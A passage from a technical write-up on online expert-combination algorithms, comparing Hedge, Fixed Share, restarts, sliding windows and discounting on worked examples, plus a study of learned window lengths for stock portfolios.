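| 10 | 0.0193 | 0.0186 | 0.0099 | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 0.0214 | 0.0207 | 0.0120 | 0.0102 |

Fixed Share improved on Hedge by only about 4% here, while the hand-designed rule roughly halved the regret. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing which experts received the shared weight, which Fixed Share can't do because it shares equally. These results come from a single run on one household's data, and the experiment didn't include an interval-covering method.

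### Sliding windows, discounting and restarts

Three simple ways to make Hedge forget are to restart it at fixed times, to use only the most recent rounds, and to discount old losses. Few tests compare these methods directly with interval-covering ones. The tests above include only one method of these kinds, NExCP, which also differs from SAOCP in how it chooses the radius. Arithmetic on the earlier example, where experts A and B change places once in 1,000 rounds, gives some idea of what a test might find. The three simple methods below use a learning rate of 0.235, tuned for 100 rounds, and the Hedge and Fixed Share rows use 0.074 as before.

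| Forecaster | Total loss, change after round 500 | Total loss, change after round 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 500 | 460 |
| Fixed Share, switching rate 1/1000 | 72 | 72 |
| Hedge restarted every 100 rounds | 32 | 79 |
| Hedge on the last 100 rounds only | 54 | 54 |
| Hedge with past losses discounted by 1% a round | 73 | 73 |

All three simple methods remove most of Hedge's loss. Restarting is the best of them if the change coincides with a restart, and the worst if the change comes halfway between restarts. The sliding window needs 50 rounds to switch, because each new round adds evidence for B and removes an old round that favoured A.

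These methods do poorly when the chosen length is too short for the data. Suppose 16 experts have random losses of 0 or 1, and one expert's average loss is 0.05 lower than the others'. A hundred rounds are too few to identify that expert reliably, so a forecaster that restarts every 100 rounds keeps missing most of the 0.05 improvement per round. Over 10,000 rounds, its total loss exceeds the best expert's by several hundred, while tuned Hedge's exceeds it by at most 118.

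Each expert can also use a window, learning only from recent observations. Jun and Ohn tried this with Gaussian processes, a flexible regression method, in a simulation of 3,000 rounds where the function to be learned changed after rounds 1,000 and 2,000. Each expert learned from only the last 250 observations, and exponential weighting without sharing combined them. The error rose little after each change, and the combination was competitive with five other online regression methods. Jun and Ohn didn't test a version without the window, so we can't tell how much the window contributed and how much the weighting did.

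Liu and Hsieh (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management*, tried to learn the window length from real data. Each of their eight experts builds a stock portfolio from the last 5, 10, 21, 30, 41, 50, 63 or 126 days, and Hedge or Fixed Share combines the portfolios. The losses include a trading cost of 0.1% of turnover. One sample covers the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index from March 2021 to February 2024, and the other covers 481 stocks from the S&P 500 index from January 2020 to August 2026. The S&P 500 sample excludes stocks that entered or left the index, which raises the returns of every method. The comparison included two classical portfolio rules that use no window, Universal Portfolio and Exponential Gradient.

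| Method | Return, Dow Jones sample | Return, S&P 500 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge over windows | 21% | 567% |
| Fixed Share over windows | 18% | 461% |
| Universal Portfolio | 49% | 205% |
| Exponential Gradient | 48% | 206% |
| 5-day window alone | 98% | 256% |
| 126-day window alone | 39% | 1,913% |
| Average of the eight windows | 41% | 645% |

Hedge beat Fixed Share on both samples, and the two classical rules beat both on the Dow Jones sample. The 5-day window was the best of the eight on one sample and the worst on the other, so nobody could have picked the right window for the second sample from the first alone.

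The average return in the last row is also what an investor would have earned by dividing the money equally among the eight windows at the start and never moving any between them, apart from small differences in trading costs. That is more than Hedge earned on either sample. Exponential weighting with learning rate 1 follows the same strategy when the loss is minus the logarithm of the return, because each expert's weight is then its share of the total wealth. Liu and Hsieh used minus the return as the loss, with a learning rate tuned for the worst case, and their weights stayed almost equal throughout. The likely reason is the same as for EDF's electricity forecasts. Daily returns differ between windows by only a small fraction of the range the tuning allows for, so the weights barely change in response.

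Fixed Share did react faster than Hedge in the paper's simulated market, where the best window changed from 63 days to 5 at a known time. The paper leaves combining its method with a strongly adaptive meta-algorithm to future work, because the trading costs of changing weights would need separate treatment on every interval.
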